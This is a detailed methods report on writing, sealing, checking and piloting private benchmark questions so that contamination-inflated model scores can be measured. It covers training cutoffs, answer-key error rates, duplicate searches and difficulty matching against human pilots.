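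The most useful date for this purpose is the last day of data collection, which the EU's AI Act has made easier to find. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has a field for the latest date of data collection. According to Li and colleagues, the date for some of the data is 6 August 2026, 14 weeks after the stated cutoff and four weeks before the release. A question posted online in June would be newer than the stated cutoff but could still be in the training data.

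Part of the difference may come from later stages of training, in which developers can use newer text than in pre-training. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for such stages with 1,713 questions about news events. Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell for events from February 2023 and again for events from December 2024, and the researchers suggest that each drop corresponds to a stage. However, the scores of Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models also fell within a week of the February date. Four developers are unlikely to have finished a training stage at almost the same time, so a change in the questions, or in a data source that all four used, is a more likely explanation.

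Asking a model does not reliably establish its training cutoff. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year before the date its developer, xAI, had stated. When Li and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra answer "I don't know" to questions about January to September 2026, it did so 96.4% of the time. Without that option, it answered 53.8% of the same questions correctly, more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

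### Models that change after release

A model's release date is a safer limit on its knowledge than its stated training cutoff. This limit is most reliable for a model with downloadable weights, because the team can save a copy before question writing begins. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can alter it at any time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training and edits to the system prompt (the instructions that a provider places before a user's message) among the possible changes. Both can add newer information.

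Many of these changes happen without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 online model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes across 29 services. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Most of the 37 probably did not involve new training data. In 34 cases the model had downloadable weights, and a company that hosts such a model has more reason to change its compression or software than to retrain it.

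It is safest to choose the target models first, save copies of the downloadable ones, record the dated version of each of the others, and only then start writing questions. If a developer updates a served model before the test is over, only the secrecy of the questions still protects that model's results.

### Dating and sealing the questions

The team should be able to prove that it did not alter the private set after seeing the scores. It can do this without revealing the questions by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file before running any model. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody can practically recover the text from the code. When the team releases the questions, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

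Hashing each question separately is better because the team can later reveal a faulty question without exposing the others. Each question also needs a long random string added before hashing. Otherwise, someone could guess a question's wording, hash the guess, and see whether the hashes match. An outside body, such as a study registry, should record the date, because the owner of a code repository can backdate entries.

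A hash proves that a question existed by a certain date, but not that it was written after the training cutoff. To show that, the team has to keep records of the writing, such as the date of each order and the edit history of each draft. These records are weaker evidence than a hash because readers must trust that the team kept them honestly.

As a further precaution, Zhang and colleagues held back a small number of GSM1k problems that had passed every check. If the main set leaks, researchers can compare a model's accuracy on it with its accuracy on these unused problems, although so few problems would reveal only a large difference.

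### New questions about old knowledge

A new question can be about an old subject. One written in December 2026 about photosynthesis or contract law can match a question from MMLU because it requires the same long-established knowledge. A question about an event in November 2026 tests whether the model has heard of the event, which no question in an older benchmark does.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose questions of the second kind. In one, the model has to name the trading day in August 2024 when the S&P 500 share index had its lowest close. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 50.2 points lower on the last four months of its initial test period than on the first four. Four older models, released before any of the events, lost only 3.9 points on average, so the later questions were not much harder. A private set of such questions would show a large gap even for a model whose public score was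 not inflated.

Recent changes can also affect questions on old subjects. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers calls for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds, although 15 had become the EU's limit in February 2024. A private question about that limit would partly measure how recent the model's information is. Reviewers should therefore reject any question whose correct answer has changed since the public benchmark appeared.

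### Choices that spoil the comparison

Many recent benchmarks keep only questions that current models fail. Patel and colleagues, for example, told problem writers that at least two of three leading models should fail each problem. This rule doesn't bias GIM's comparison of public and private problems, because it applied to both. But if a team filters only its private questions this way, the filter alone creates an accuracy gap between the two sets.

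Suppose two models each answer 80% of the drafts correctly, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. If the team keeps only the drafts that the first model got wrong, the second will get 40% of them right. If the second model scores 80% on the public set, the raw gap will be 40 points even though its public score isn't inflated. If only three in ten private questions were selected this way, the gap would still be 12 points. Question writers can cause the same problem by trying drafts on a chatbot and submitting the ones it gets wrong, which also exposes the questions.

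Copying the public questions too closely has the opposite effect. If a private question is a public one with new names and numbers, a model that has memorised the solution can reuse it. This inflates the private score too, so the gap between the two scores understates the inflation in the public score. ConStat missed inflation for this reason when it relied on rewordings of GSM8K. A private question should therefore match a public question's features without keeping its plot or its sequence of calculations.

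Taking questions from published sources is risky even if the question writer changes the wording. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks that ask a model to repair a bug from a public software project. Developers often train models on recent copies of such projects, which usually contain the repair already. For six benchmarks, the researchers found more than 85% of the source projects in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training. Over half of the repairs were still present in the projects' code. A newly worded question about one of those bugs would still have an answer that was already published. A private question can require old knowledge, but the problem and its solution must not have been published before.

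Language models can draft questions far more cheaply than people can, and the drafts are often correct. Li and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol to write questions from financial research reports, and a panel of three experts approved, by majority vote, all 126 questions it reviewed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions from textbooks and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them. The system leaves out the textbooks' own exercises to avoid reproducing them. An expert found errors in 3% of a random sample of the machine learning questions, and another expert found none in two samples of the finance questions.

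However, a correct question is not necessarily comparable to those in the public set. The textbook system's easy and medium drafts were overwhelmingly straightforward, often requiring only the recall of a definition, so the team kept only hard questions. A study that has to reproduce MMLU's mix of difficulty cannot discard the easier ones. The 12 models that the team tested also included those that wrote and checked the questions, and a model may find questions written by itself or a closely related model unusually easy. Li and colleagues found no clear sign of such an advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini and Qwen models on questions from a simple program as well as on those from GPT-6.1 Sol. But a model may still draft a question by recalling an old one, which defeats the purpose of writing after the cutoff.

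Both GIM and GSM1k therefore barred their question writers from using language models, and the GSM1k instructions warned that writers could lose their place on the project if caught. A ban alone is unlikely to be enough, because a chatbot can produce a plausible draft in seconds and writers paid per draft have a reason to use one. Paying by the hour weakens that incentive. The team can also ask some writers to work in supervised sessions, then check whether their drafts differ from the rest in style, length or the share that passes review.

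### What the writing costs

GSM1k's total of about $180,000 covers writing, solving, quality checks and difficulty tests. At an average wage of $22.50 an hour, that is about 8,000 hours of work, or 6.6 hours for each problem in the final set. GIM's 11 hours per problem add up to roughly 9,000 hours. That includes writing detailed marking criteria for most of the problems, which multiple-choice questions do not need. GIM also required problems that leading models could not solve.

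Four domains with 150 questions each require 600 finished questions, which would cost about $90,000 at GSM1k's price per question. Specialists charge more, so the table shows the cost at three assumed rates of pay.

| Work per finished question | Total hours | At $25 an hour | At $50 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours, as for GSM1k | 4,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
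| 11 hours, as for GIM | 6,600 | $165,000 | $330,000 | $660,000 |

For a benchmark like MMLU, $200,000 is a reasonable starting budget, with more for domains that need lawyers or doctors. At 80% accuracy, the minimum detectable effect is about 4.7 points for the four domains pooled with equal weight and about 9 points for a single domain.

Drafting the questions with a language model would cost much less. The experts who checked the textbook questions spent about 24 minutes on each, or 240 hours for 600 questions, which would cost $12,000 at $50 an hour. The saving would be attractive for most benchmarks, but here it would risk making the new questions less similar to the public ones, and the comparison depends on that similarity.

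## Checking answers and novelty without exposing the questions

Reddy and Karmakar want the private questions "verified offline" but do not define the phrase. It should mean checking that each question is correct, clear and new without sending its text to a search engine, chatbot or other outside service. Their own overlap search would break this rule if used on private questions, because they sent the first 150 characters of each MMLU question to Tavily, a web search service. That did no harm because MMLU was already public, but 150 characters can be most of a short private question. Browser-based grammar checkers, translation sites and the AI assistants in online documents can also expose a question.

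### How a wrong answer key changes the gap

If the key is wrong and the model is right, the marking counts the model's answer as an error. Let p be the model's accuracy against the true answers, e the share of questions with a wrong key, and w how often the model happens to give the wrong answer in the key. Its measured accuracy is

p(1 − e) + we

so it loses e(p − w). A model that is right 90% of the time and never matches a wrong key loses 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5 points if 5% of the private key is wrong. In a set of 200 questions, ten bad keys are enough. Writing more questions with the same error rate does not reduce the loss.

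Subtracting a reference model's gap corrects only part of this error. A reference model that is right 60% of the time loses 3 points because of the same answer keys, so the target's adjusted gap is still 1.5 points too large.

Errors in the public answer key normally lower the public score and shrink the gap. But if the model has memorised the wrong answers, w is 1 and the errors raise its score. The table shows a model that is right on 90% of sound questions in both sets. In the last two rows, it has memorised the wrong public answers and nothing else.

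| Public key | Private key | Public score | Private score | Raw gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | No errors | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| No errors | 5% wrong | 90.0% | 85.5% | 4.5 |
| 5% wrong | No errors | 85.5% | 90.0% | −4.5 |
| 5% wrong | 5% wrong | 85.5% | 85.5% | 0 |
| 5% wrong, memorised | No errors | 90.5% | 90.0% | 0.5 |
| 5% wrong, memorised | 5% wrong | 90.5% | 85.5% | 5.0 |

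The fifth row shows the danger of cleaning only the private set. Memorisation has raised the public score from 85.5% to 90.5%, but the raw gap between the public and private scores is only half a point.

### Error rates in well-known benchmarks

An error rate of 5% is realistic. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts re-examine 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate from this sample, called MMLU-Redux, that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Many of the wrong answer keys there belonged to simple questions, which suggests that someone copied them incorrectly from the source. Other questions have two right answers or refer to an equation that the test-taker can't see.

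In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of 15 older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong keys and removed badly written questions, such as a GSM8K problem that mentions ten cattle stalls and then twenty. Their results table lists 26 bad questions and one wrong key among 300 from GSM8K, or 9%, although the introduction gives 5%. For high-school mathematics in MMLU, they found only two faulty questions in 270. These counts are lower bounds, because the method misses a faulty question if every model agrees with the key.

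Humanity's Last Exam has much higher error rates. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be wrong or misleading in light of published research. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, by contrast, calls the questions "precise and unambiguous".

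Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which does not affect scores. On the text-only questions, seven models gained about 8 to 12 points overall, and 30 to 40 points on the questions where the team had changed the wording or the answer. Dividing the first gain by the second suggests that those questions make up about a quarter of the total. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team used models' answers to help decide which answer keys to question.

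The organisers' selection method probably contributed to the errors. They received over 70,000 submissions and sent human reviewers only the 13,000 or so that leading models had failed. A model almost always "fails" a question whose answer key is wrong. If 5% of the submissions had wrong keys, nearly all of those 3,500 questions would have passed the filter and made up about 27% of what the reviewers received. The Decoder reports that the reviewers then spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

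Work to fix faulty questions in HLE continues. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling, released in September 2026, as a continually corrected version for when leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions prevent further gains. It also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original's. Research communities also helped clean HLE-Diamond, the 1,000-question version, but Artificial Analysis gives no estimate of the errors that remain. A study that uses HLE-Diamond as its public set should therefore check a sample of the questions.

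### The blind second solution

Each question writer first submits a full solution and names any sources. A second person with similar expertise then answers the question without seeing the writer's answer or solution. This takes longer than reading the solution and approving it, but it is much better at revealing mistakes, because a reviewer can miss a wrong step in a plausible argument. The second solver also notes anything unclear and says whether their answer was a guess.

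Agreement with the key does not prove that the key is right. Two experts can share a misconception, and someone who guesses on a four-option question will match a wrong key about a quarter of the time. The team should therefore treat a guess as a disagreement even if it matches the key.

Discarding every question on which the two solutions differ, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k, can remove more sound questions than faulty ones. Suppose a team has 1,000 drafts, and the second solver gets 96% of the easy sound questions and 60% of the hard ones right:

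| Type of draft | Drafts | Solutions differ | Left after discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sound and easy | 650 | 26 | 624 |
| Sound and hard | 300 | 120 | 180 |

Three-quarters of the 196 discarded drafts were sound, and discarding them reduced the share of hard questions from 32% of all sound drafts to 22% of the final set. A model that gets 95% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones right would score 87.1% on all the sound drafts but 89.4% on the final set. The filter alone would raise its score by 2.3 points and hide that much inflation. This may partly explain why people found GSM1k slightly easier than GSM8K. If so, the true inflation in GSM8K scores is a little larger than the gaps the study measured.

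### Settling disagreements

Instead of discarding these questions, the team should send them to a third expert. This person first solves the question alone, then reads the two earlier solutions without being told which is the author's. There are four possible rulings:

- The author is right and the second solver made a mistake. The question stays as it is, however many people would get it wrong.
- The question is clear but the key is wrong. The team corrects the key and keeps the question.
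- The wording is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. The author makes the smallest change that fixes it, and a new solver answers the revised question blind. If fixing it would change what the question tests, the team drops it.
- The experts cannot agree on an answer. The team drops the question and records why.

Zhai and colleagues used similar rules for their revisions. Two independent teams proposed repairs to each faulty question, and a third group of experts chose between the repairs or combined them. The researchers also recorded the changes. When the material is very difficult, many questions can end up in the last category, as their 689 uncertain questions did. Uncertainty was most common in engineering, the humanities and physics. A private set that loses many uncertain questions needs replacements on the same topics to stay balanced.

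The third expert should also check a random sample of the questions on which the first two people agreed. If the expert checks 60 and finds no errors, the error rate among all the questions they agreed on could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Checking 150 without finding an error lowers that limit to 2%.

### Applying the same check to the public questions

Thoroughly checking the private questions can distort the comparison if the public benchmark still contains errors. MMLU's estimated error rate of 6.49% could lower the score of a model with 90% accuracy by up to 5.8 points, if its answer never matched the key on a faulty question. Comparing that score with the model's score on an error-free private set could therefore hide almost 6 points of inflation. The real figure would be lower, since a model can often match the key on a question that is merely unclear.

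A random sample of public questions should go through the same procedure as the new ones, with the published key in place of the author's answer. The public questions that served as specifications for the new ones are a convenient sample. Reviewers should receive both kinds shuffled together and unlabelled, so that they apply the same standard to each. They may recognise some of the public questions, but they should handle every question as if it were private. The main comparison then uses only the questions that passed, from both sets.

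This is affordable for a small study. With 200 private and 200 public questions, and disagreements on a fifth of them, the study would need 400 second solutions and 80 rulings. If each takes 24 minutes, the time experts spent checking each textbook question, the work comes to 192 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs $9,600, half of it for the public sample.

Checking all 14,042 MMLU questions would take far more work, but a team can use the 5,700 that Gema and colleagues have already labelled. It would have to weight the subjects, because MMLU-Redux has 100 questions from each, whereas MMLU has many more on law than on most other subjects. The shuffled sample is still worth having, because Gema and colleagues' experts looked up the original source of a question wherever they could, which is impossible for a newly written question. Reviewers also differ in what they count as faulty. The experts'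 agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 1.0 for formal logic but only 0.64 for human sexuality.

All checking should be finished before any target model sees the private set. Running the models first and inspecting only the questions they miss, as Vendrow and colleagues did, takes less work and suits their purpose of finding the mistakes that strong models still make. In a test for inflated scores, however, it would remove ambiguous questions that a model got wrong and keep those it got right by luck.

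Public questions with wrong answer keys can also help reveal memorisation. Gema and colleagues found that models matched the key on faulty questions in professional law and formal logic about as often as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models may have memorised the answers. But some of these faulty questions are unclear or have two right answers, so a model can match the key without having seen them. For example, a model can answer a law question that fails to mention US law by assuming that US law applies. A better test would use only questions with a plainly wrong key and check whether the target model gives the keyed answer much more often than the reference models do.

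### Checking calculations and facts

Reviewers can check many answers with a short program on their own machine. They can solve an equation both algebraically and numerically, or run the code in a programming question. Zhai and colleagues found that a chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam gave incorrect molecular masses, so no answer could satisfy all its conditions. Putting the figures into a single equation would have revealed the error.

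A program cannot tell whether a question asks for the right thing. Another question from the same benchmark concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model proposes words and a second accepts or rejects them. It asked for the expected acceptance rate if both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because small differences in how the hardware calculates can make the two runs differ. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An experiment on real hardware might have supported the original answer, so the question needed an expert's judgment. It would have been clearer if it had specified theory or hardware.

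For factual questions, the team can download textbooks, laws and a copy of Wikipedia, then search them on an offline computer. If these don't contain the answer, a reviewer can search the web for the general topic. Suppose a question asks whether a buyer can enforce a spoken agreement to buy a house after paying a third of the price and moving in. The reviewer could search for "statute of frauds", the rule that requires such contracts to be in writing, then download a few full articles and look for the relevant exception in them. The search should leave out the facts of the case, any names or numbers, and the answer options. Searching before the author writes the question is safer still, because there is no text to reveal.

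### Searching for earlier versions of a question

Reviewers should reject a draft question only if an earlier version of the question itself exists, not because its answer is online. Reddy and Karmakar's web searches found the correct answer to 25.3% of the MMLU questions, and a private set for MMLU should draw on the same textbook knowledge.

Humanity's Last Exam applied a different standard, removing questions whose answers people could easily find online. To identify candidates, its organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, which involved sending the questions to online models from OpenAI and Perplexity. Removing searchable questions makes sense for a benchmark meant to resist searching, but in a test for inflated scores it would make the private set harder than the public one.

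The duplicate search should start with the whole public benchmark, including any practice questions released with it, and continue with other benchmarks on the same subjects. The team can then search openly available training data, such as Olmo 3's. All of these searches can run locally on downloaded copies.

Reddy and Karmakar's word-matching rule works as well on these copies as on search results. Their threshold is 30%, so a 40-word question, which has 33 overlapping eight-word strings, is flagged if at least ten of them appear in one document. Their second condition, that the answer must also appear, is best left out here, because a question published without its answer may still have reached the training data along with a discussion of it.

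A search for matching eight-word strings can miss a copied question if every eighth word has been changed, so the team should also run an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Many such models are free to download. For each private question, the program finds the ten closest texts, and a person reads them to see whether any poses the same problem. The team should not rely on the similarity score alone, because two questions on photosynthesis can be close without being duplicates.

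The team can easily test the search by rewording 20 known questions from the downloaded collection and mixing them with the drafts before running it. If the search finds only 12 of the 20, it will probably miss many real duplicates too, and the team should read more of the closest texts for each question or try another embedding model. Even a search that finds all 20 covers only the collections the team has downloaded. Reviewers can extend it by downloading whole sets of practice questions on a topic and comparing them with the drafts, but no search can rule out a copy in a developer's private training data.

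## Matching difficulty by piloting on people

A new question can be correct, clear and original but still harder than the public ones. To check for this, the team has people answer both new and public questions before any model does. Reddy and Karmakar propose such a pilot but leave open how many people it needs, who they should be and what to do with the results. The basic measure is the solve rate, the share of people who answer a question correctly. The team wants the private set to have the same spread of solve rates as the public one, so that both have the same mix of easy and hard questions.

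### Mixed booklets

Each participant should answer old and new questions in one sitting, shuffled together and unlabelled, with the same time limit for every question. If people answer all the old questions first, practice or tiredness changes how well they do on the new ones, and the effect looks like a difference in difficulty. Giving each set to a separate group has a similar problem, because one group may be stronger.

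Few people can concentrate on 300 questions, so the team divides the questions among overlapping booklets. It can split 150 public and 150 private questions into 30 blocks of ten, each with five public and five private questions. Booklet 1 contains blocks 1, 2 and 3, booklet 2 contains blocks 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to booklet 30, which contains blocks 30, 1 and 2. Ten people take each booklet, and each person gets the questions in a different random order. Every question appears in three booklets, so 30 people answer it.

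That makes 300 participants and 9,000 answers. At 3 minutes an answer, the pilot takes 450 hours, or 90 minutes per person. At $25 an hour it costs $11,250, a modest addition to the cost of writing the questions. Testing people in person costs more. For *ARC-AGI-2*, a benchmark of visual puzzles, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) paid participants $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. At those rates, 300 sessions would cost $34,500 to $45,000 before bonuses.

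If the true solve rate of a question is 70%, the standard error with 30 answers is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8 points

The 95% interval runs from about 54% to 86%, which is too wide to show whether the question is easy or hard. Halving the standard error would take 120 people. The average solve rate for each set is far more precise, because each set receives 4,500 answers. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1 point, so the pilot would detect a true difference of 2.7 points with 80% power.

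This precision applies to the 300 questions in the pilot. If a model's public score comes from the whole benchmark, the 150 piloted public questions are only a sample of the questions it answered. If individual questions' solve rates typically differ from the benchmark's average by 20 points, the average of 150 randomly chosen questions will typically be off by 1.6 points. The team can avoid this extra error by reporting the models' accuracy on the piloted public questions as well as on the full benchmark.

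A very small pilot, such as GSM1k's timed test with 14 people, establishes almost nothing. People solved only about four problems per round, and the standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues give, 0.93 and 1.11 problems, imply a standard error of about 0.39 problems for the difference between rounds if the rounds are independent. The test would have had 80% power only if GSM1k slowed people down by more than a quarter. Marking the roughly 60 answers to each set for accuracy would not have helped much, because at a solve rate of 80% the minimum detectable difference is more than 20 percentage points, far larger than any model's accuracy gap between the two sets.

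### Whom to recruit

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 need no specialist knowledge, so Chollet and colleagues could recruit testers from the general public. Questions on contract law or virology need to be piloted on people who have studied the subject. On four-option law questions, people without legal training would score little above the 25% expected from guessing, whether the questions were easy or hard, so the public and private sets would appear to match even if they differed greatly in difficulty.

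The same thing happens when nearly everyone succeeds. Suppose the private set is half a logit harder than the public one. A group that solves 62% of the public questions would solve 50% of the private ones, a drop of 12 points. For a group that solves 95% of the public questions, the same difference in difficulty would lower the score by only 3 points, to 92%.

The team should therefore look for people who solve perhaps 50% to 80% of the public questions. It can try 20 public questions on a dozen candidates before recruiting the rest. For many professional subjects, students close to their final exams suit this better than experienced practitioners, because they cost less and fewer of them get everything right. Exam boards also pilot questions on students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each answered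 by more than 300 medical students in field tests.

Students may have already seen some of the public questions, because many of MMLU's questions came from practice exams. Someone who has revised with those questions will find the public set easier, which will make the private set look too hard. The study would then mistake part of the inflation in a model's public score for a difference in difficulty. Participants should mark any question they remember seeing, and the team should exclude those answers.

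Some benchmarks have no suitable group of people to pilot on. If specialists in the right field solve only one in twenty of the questions, the team can't tell a hard question from an impossible one with a pilot of ordinary size. It then has to rely on reference models and on matching the questions' visible features, and it should report that nobody measured the difficulty on people.

Participants also need a reason to try. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation paid people $5 for every game they solved, but some abandoned the harder games and rushed through as many easy ones as they could, so the foundation excluded their sessions. Offering a bonus for the whole booklet, with no skipping, removes the incentive to do this.

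Careless answers are a bigger problem online. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A third of unscreened workers failed an attention check, compared with 2.6% of those whose previous work had a high approval rate. A few very easy questions in each booklet can serve as an attention check. The team should set the rule for excluding people before it looks at the results, and apply it without knowing how each person did on each set.

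### Keeping chatbots out

A participant who secretly uses a chatbot does more damage than one who guesses. Guessing lowers both solve rates by similar amounts, but a chatbot may have memorised the public questions. Suppose 30% of participants copy answers from a model that scores 90% on the public set and 82% on the private one, and inflation causes the whole gap. Everyone else solves 70% of both sets. The pilot would give average solve rates of 76.0% and 73.6%, so the team would conclude that the private set is 2.4 points harder and subtract that difference, which is part of the inflation it set out to measure. The chatbot's provider would also have received the private questions.

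GIM illustrates how chatbots can affect human results. Patel and colleagues had 246 people work on its problems using any tool they liked, including language models. The average participant's ability was 0.13 logits, near the middle of the models tested. The best 15 participants together reached 1.73, above every model working alone. Allowing language models was reasonable because Patel and colleagues wanted to know how well people do with AI, but it means that the human scores can't show how hard the problems are for people without AI.

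The surest protection is to test people in person, on computers without internet access and with their phones put away. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested up to 34 people at a time in a conference room, so testing 300 people would take at least nine sessions. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a permanent testing centre in San Francisco, with sessions three days a week.

Specialists may live too far apart to be tested in one place. If some take part from home, with a supervisor watching by camera, the team should test others in person and compare the two groups. A larger difference between scores on old and new questions in the home group could indicate cheating, as could correct answers to long questions within a few seconds.

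### Comparing people who answered different questions

A plain solve rate can mislead if stronger people happened to receive certain booklets. The booklets in the design above overlap so that a statistical model can correct for this. The simplest is the Rasch model, the basic form of item response theory. *Psychometrics of MOOCs*, a study of online courses, writes it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

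where p is the probability that a person answers a question correctly, θ is the person's ability and δ is the question's difficulty, both in logits. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Unlike the model used for GIM, the Rasch model assumes that all questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply, so it needs less data.

Questions that appear in more than one booklet are called anchors. Suppose one group solves 80% of the anchors and another solves 70%. In logits, the first group is stronger by 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54. If 60% of the weaker group solve some other question, the model predicts that about 72% of the stronger group would have solved it, assuming everyone within a group has the same ability. Random assignment already makes the groups similar on average, so the correction is usually small within one pilot. It matters more when the team compares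 questions that different people answered months apart.

The usual recommendations on sample size come from exams and health questionnaires:

- *The Shoulder Function Index (SFInX)* cites a guideline of 100 people for estimating a question's difficulty to within half a logit, with 95% confidence. If the questions suit the group's ability, 64 are enough; if they suit it badly, it takes 144.
- *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* gives a minimum of 108 for the Rasch model at 99% confidence.
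- *A protocol for chronic pain outcome measurement enhancement by linking PROMIS-29 scale* cites 200 for questions with two possible results. The standard error of a difficulty is then 0.14 to 0.21 logits.
- *Psychometric evaluation of the 28-item coping orientation to problems experienced inventory* cites 250 to 500 for models that also estimate how sharply each question separates people.

Even half a logit is a wide margin. For a question that 70% of people solve, it covers everything from 59% to 79%. Collecting 100 answers to each of 300 questions would take 1,500 hours, which is mostly unnecessary for this purpose. Exam boards need an accurate difficulty for each question because different candidates receive different questions. A test for inflation needs two sets that are equally hard overall, and 30 answers per question are enough to measure that well, though too few for the more elaborate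 statistical models.

### How matching went wrong with ImageNet

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the study that inspired GSM1k, matched its new test set using this kind of human measurement, and the match was still wrong. ImageNet tests whether a model can tell which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new pictures from Flickr, which had also supplied the original ones. About ten online workers per picture judged whether it fitted its label. The share who said yes, which the researchers called the selection frequency, plays the same role as a solve rate, because a picture that few people recognise is probably hard or mislabelled.

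The researchers then chose ten new pictures for each category, matching the original set's distribution of selection frequencies. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 60% and 80%, they chose four of the ten new ones from that range. By this measure the new set, ImageNet-v2, was slightly easier, with an average frequency of 73% compared with 71% for the original. Yet models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original.

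Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture from both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. Better pay and stricter screening may explain why both figures rose, but not why the order reversed, since the workers saw old and new pictures mixed in the same grids.

The cause was chance error in the first measurement. With only ten workers, the measured frequency was too high for some pictures and too low for others. ImageNet's makers had already discarded the pictures that people found hard to recognise, whereas the new candidates came straight from Flickr and were harder on average. A candidate that measured 80% was therefore more likely to be a hard picture with too high a score than an easy one with too low a score. As a result, the old pictures that measured 80% were, on average, easier than the new ones paired with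 them.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time. The two piles now have identical results, and someone would have to flip the coins again to detect the difference between them.

They also derive a formula for a simplified case. True selection frequencies in the pool of candidates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. In the original set they follow the same distribution with α + 1 in place of α, which makes it easier. If n people judge each candidate, the matched set is a mixture of the two distributions:

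n / (n + α + β) × original + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × pool

In effect, a share of the new set is drawn from the pool without matching. If both parameters are 2, the average true rate is 60% in the original set and 50% in the pool. With ten people, that share is 4/14, or 29%, so the matched set's average is 57.1%, an error of 2.9 points.

| People per question | Share of the pool's difference that remains | True average of the "matched" set | Error (points) |
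|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 55.6% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 29% | 57.1% | 2.9 |
| 30 | 12% | 58.8% | 1.2 |
| 40 | 9% | 59.1% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4% | 59.6% | 0.4 |

More questions would not reduce this error, because it shifts the whole set in one direction. If the drafts are harder on average than the public questions, the private set stays too hard after matching, and the language models' public scores look inflated. If the drafts are easier, the private set stays too easy, which hides inflation. The errors cancel if the drafts and the public questions have the same distribution of difficulty before matching, which is another reason to write the drafts carefully to a specification.

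The original data contain signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the models' drop grew from 12 to 14 points. They then corrected the original drop, which averaged 11.7 points across the models, for the difference in selection frequency. Reweighting the new pictures by the 40-worker frequencies cut the drop to 5.7 points. Even 40 judgments contain some chance error, and estimating and removing the remaining bias cut it to 4.6. Modelling the true frequencies directly left 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About 70% of the original drop therefore came from the way the researchers had matched the pictures.

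The last 3.6 points may not reflect overfitting to the old test set either. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They attributed a substantial part of the original drop to pictures with several valid labels, such as a desk with a computer on it, where the answer key accepts only one. They cite an estimate that 34.4% of the new pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 30.0% of the old. People may also be less sure about such pictures, so this explanation may overlap with the first, and the two effects can't simply be added. If a private set had a larger share of questions with several valid answers than the public one, models would score lower on it for the same reason, even after a careful pilot.

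### Selecting on one pilot and measuring on another

The remedy is to choose the private questions using one pilot and measure their difficulty in a second, with different people. The luck that helped a question through the first pilot does not carry over to the second, so the second average is unbiased. The second pilot has to include both the public and private questions. The ImageNet averages rose by 8 to 14 points between the two measurements because the conditions had changed, so comparing the new set's second result with the old set's first would have been meaningless.

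The second pilot can be smaller, since only the averages matter. Ten answers to each of 300 questions take 150 hours and cost $3,750 at $25 an hour. The difference between the two average solve rates then has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

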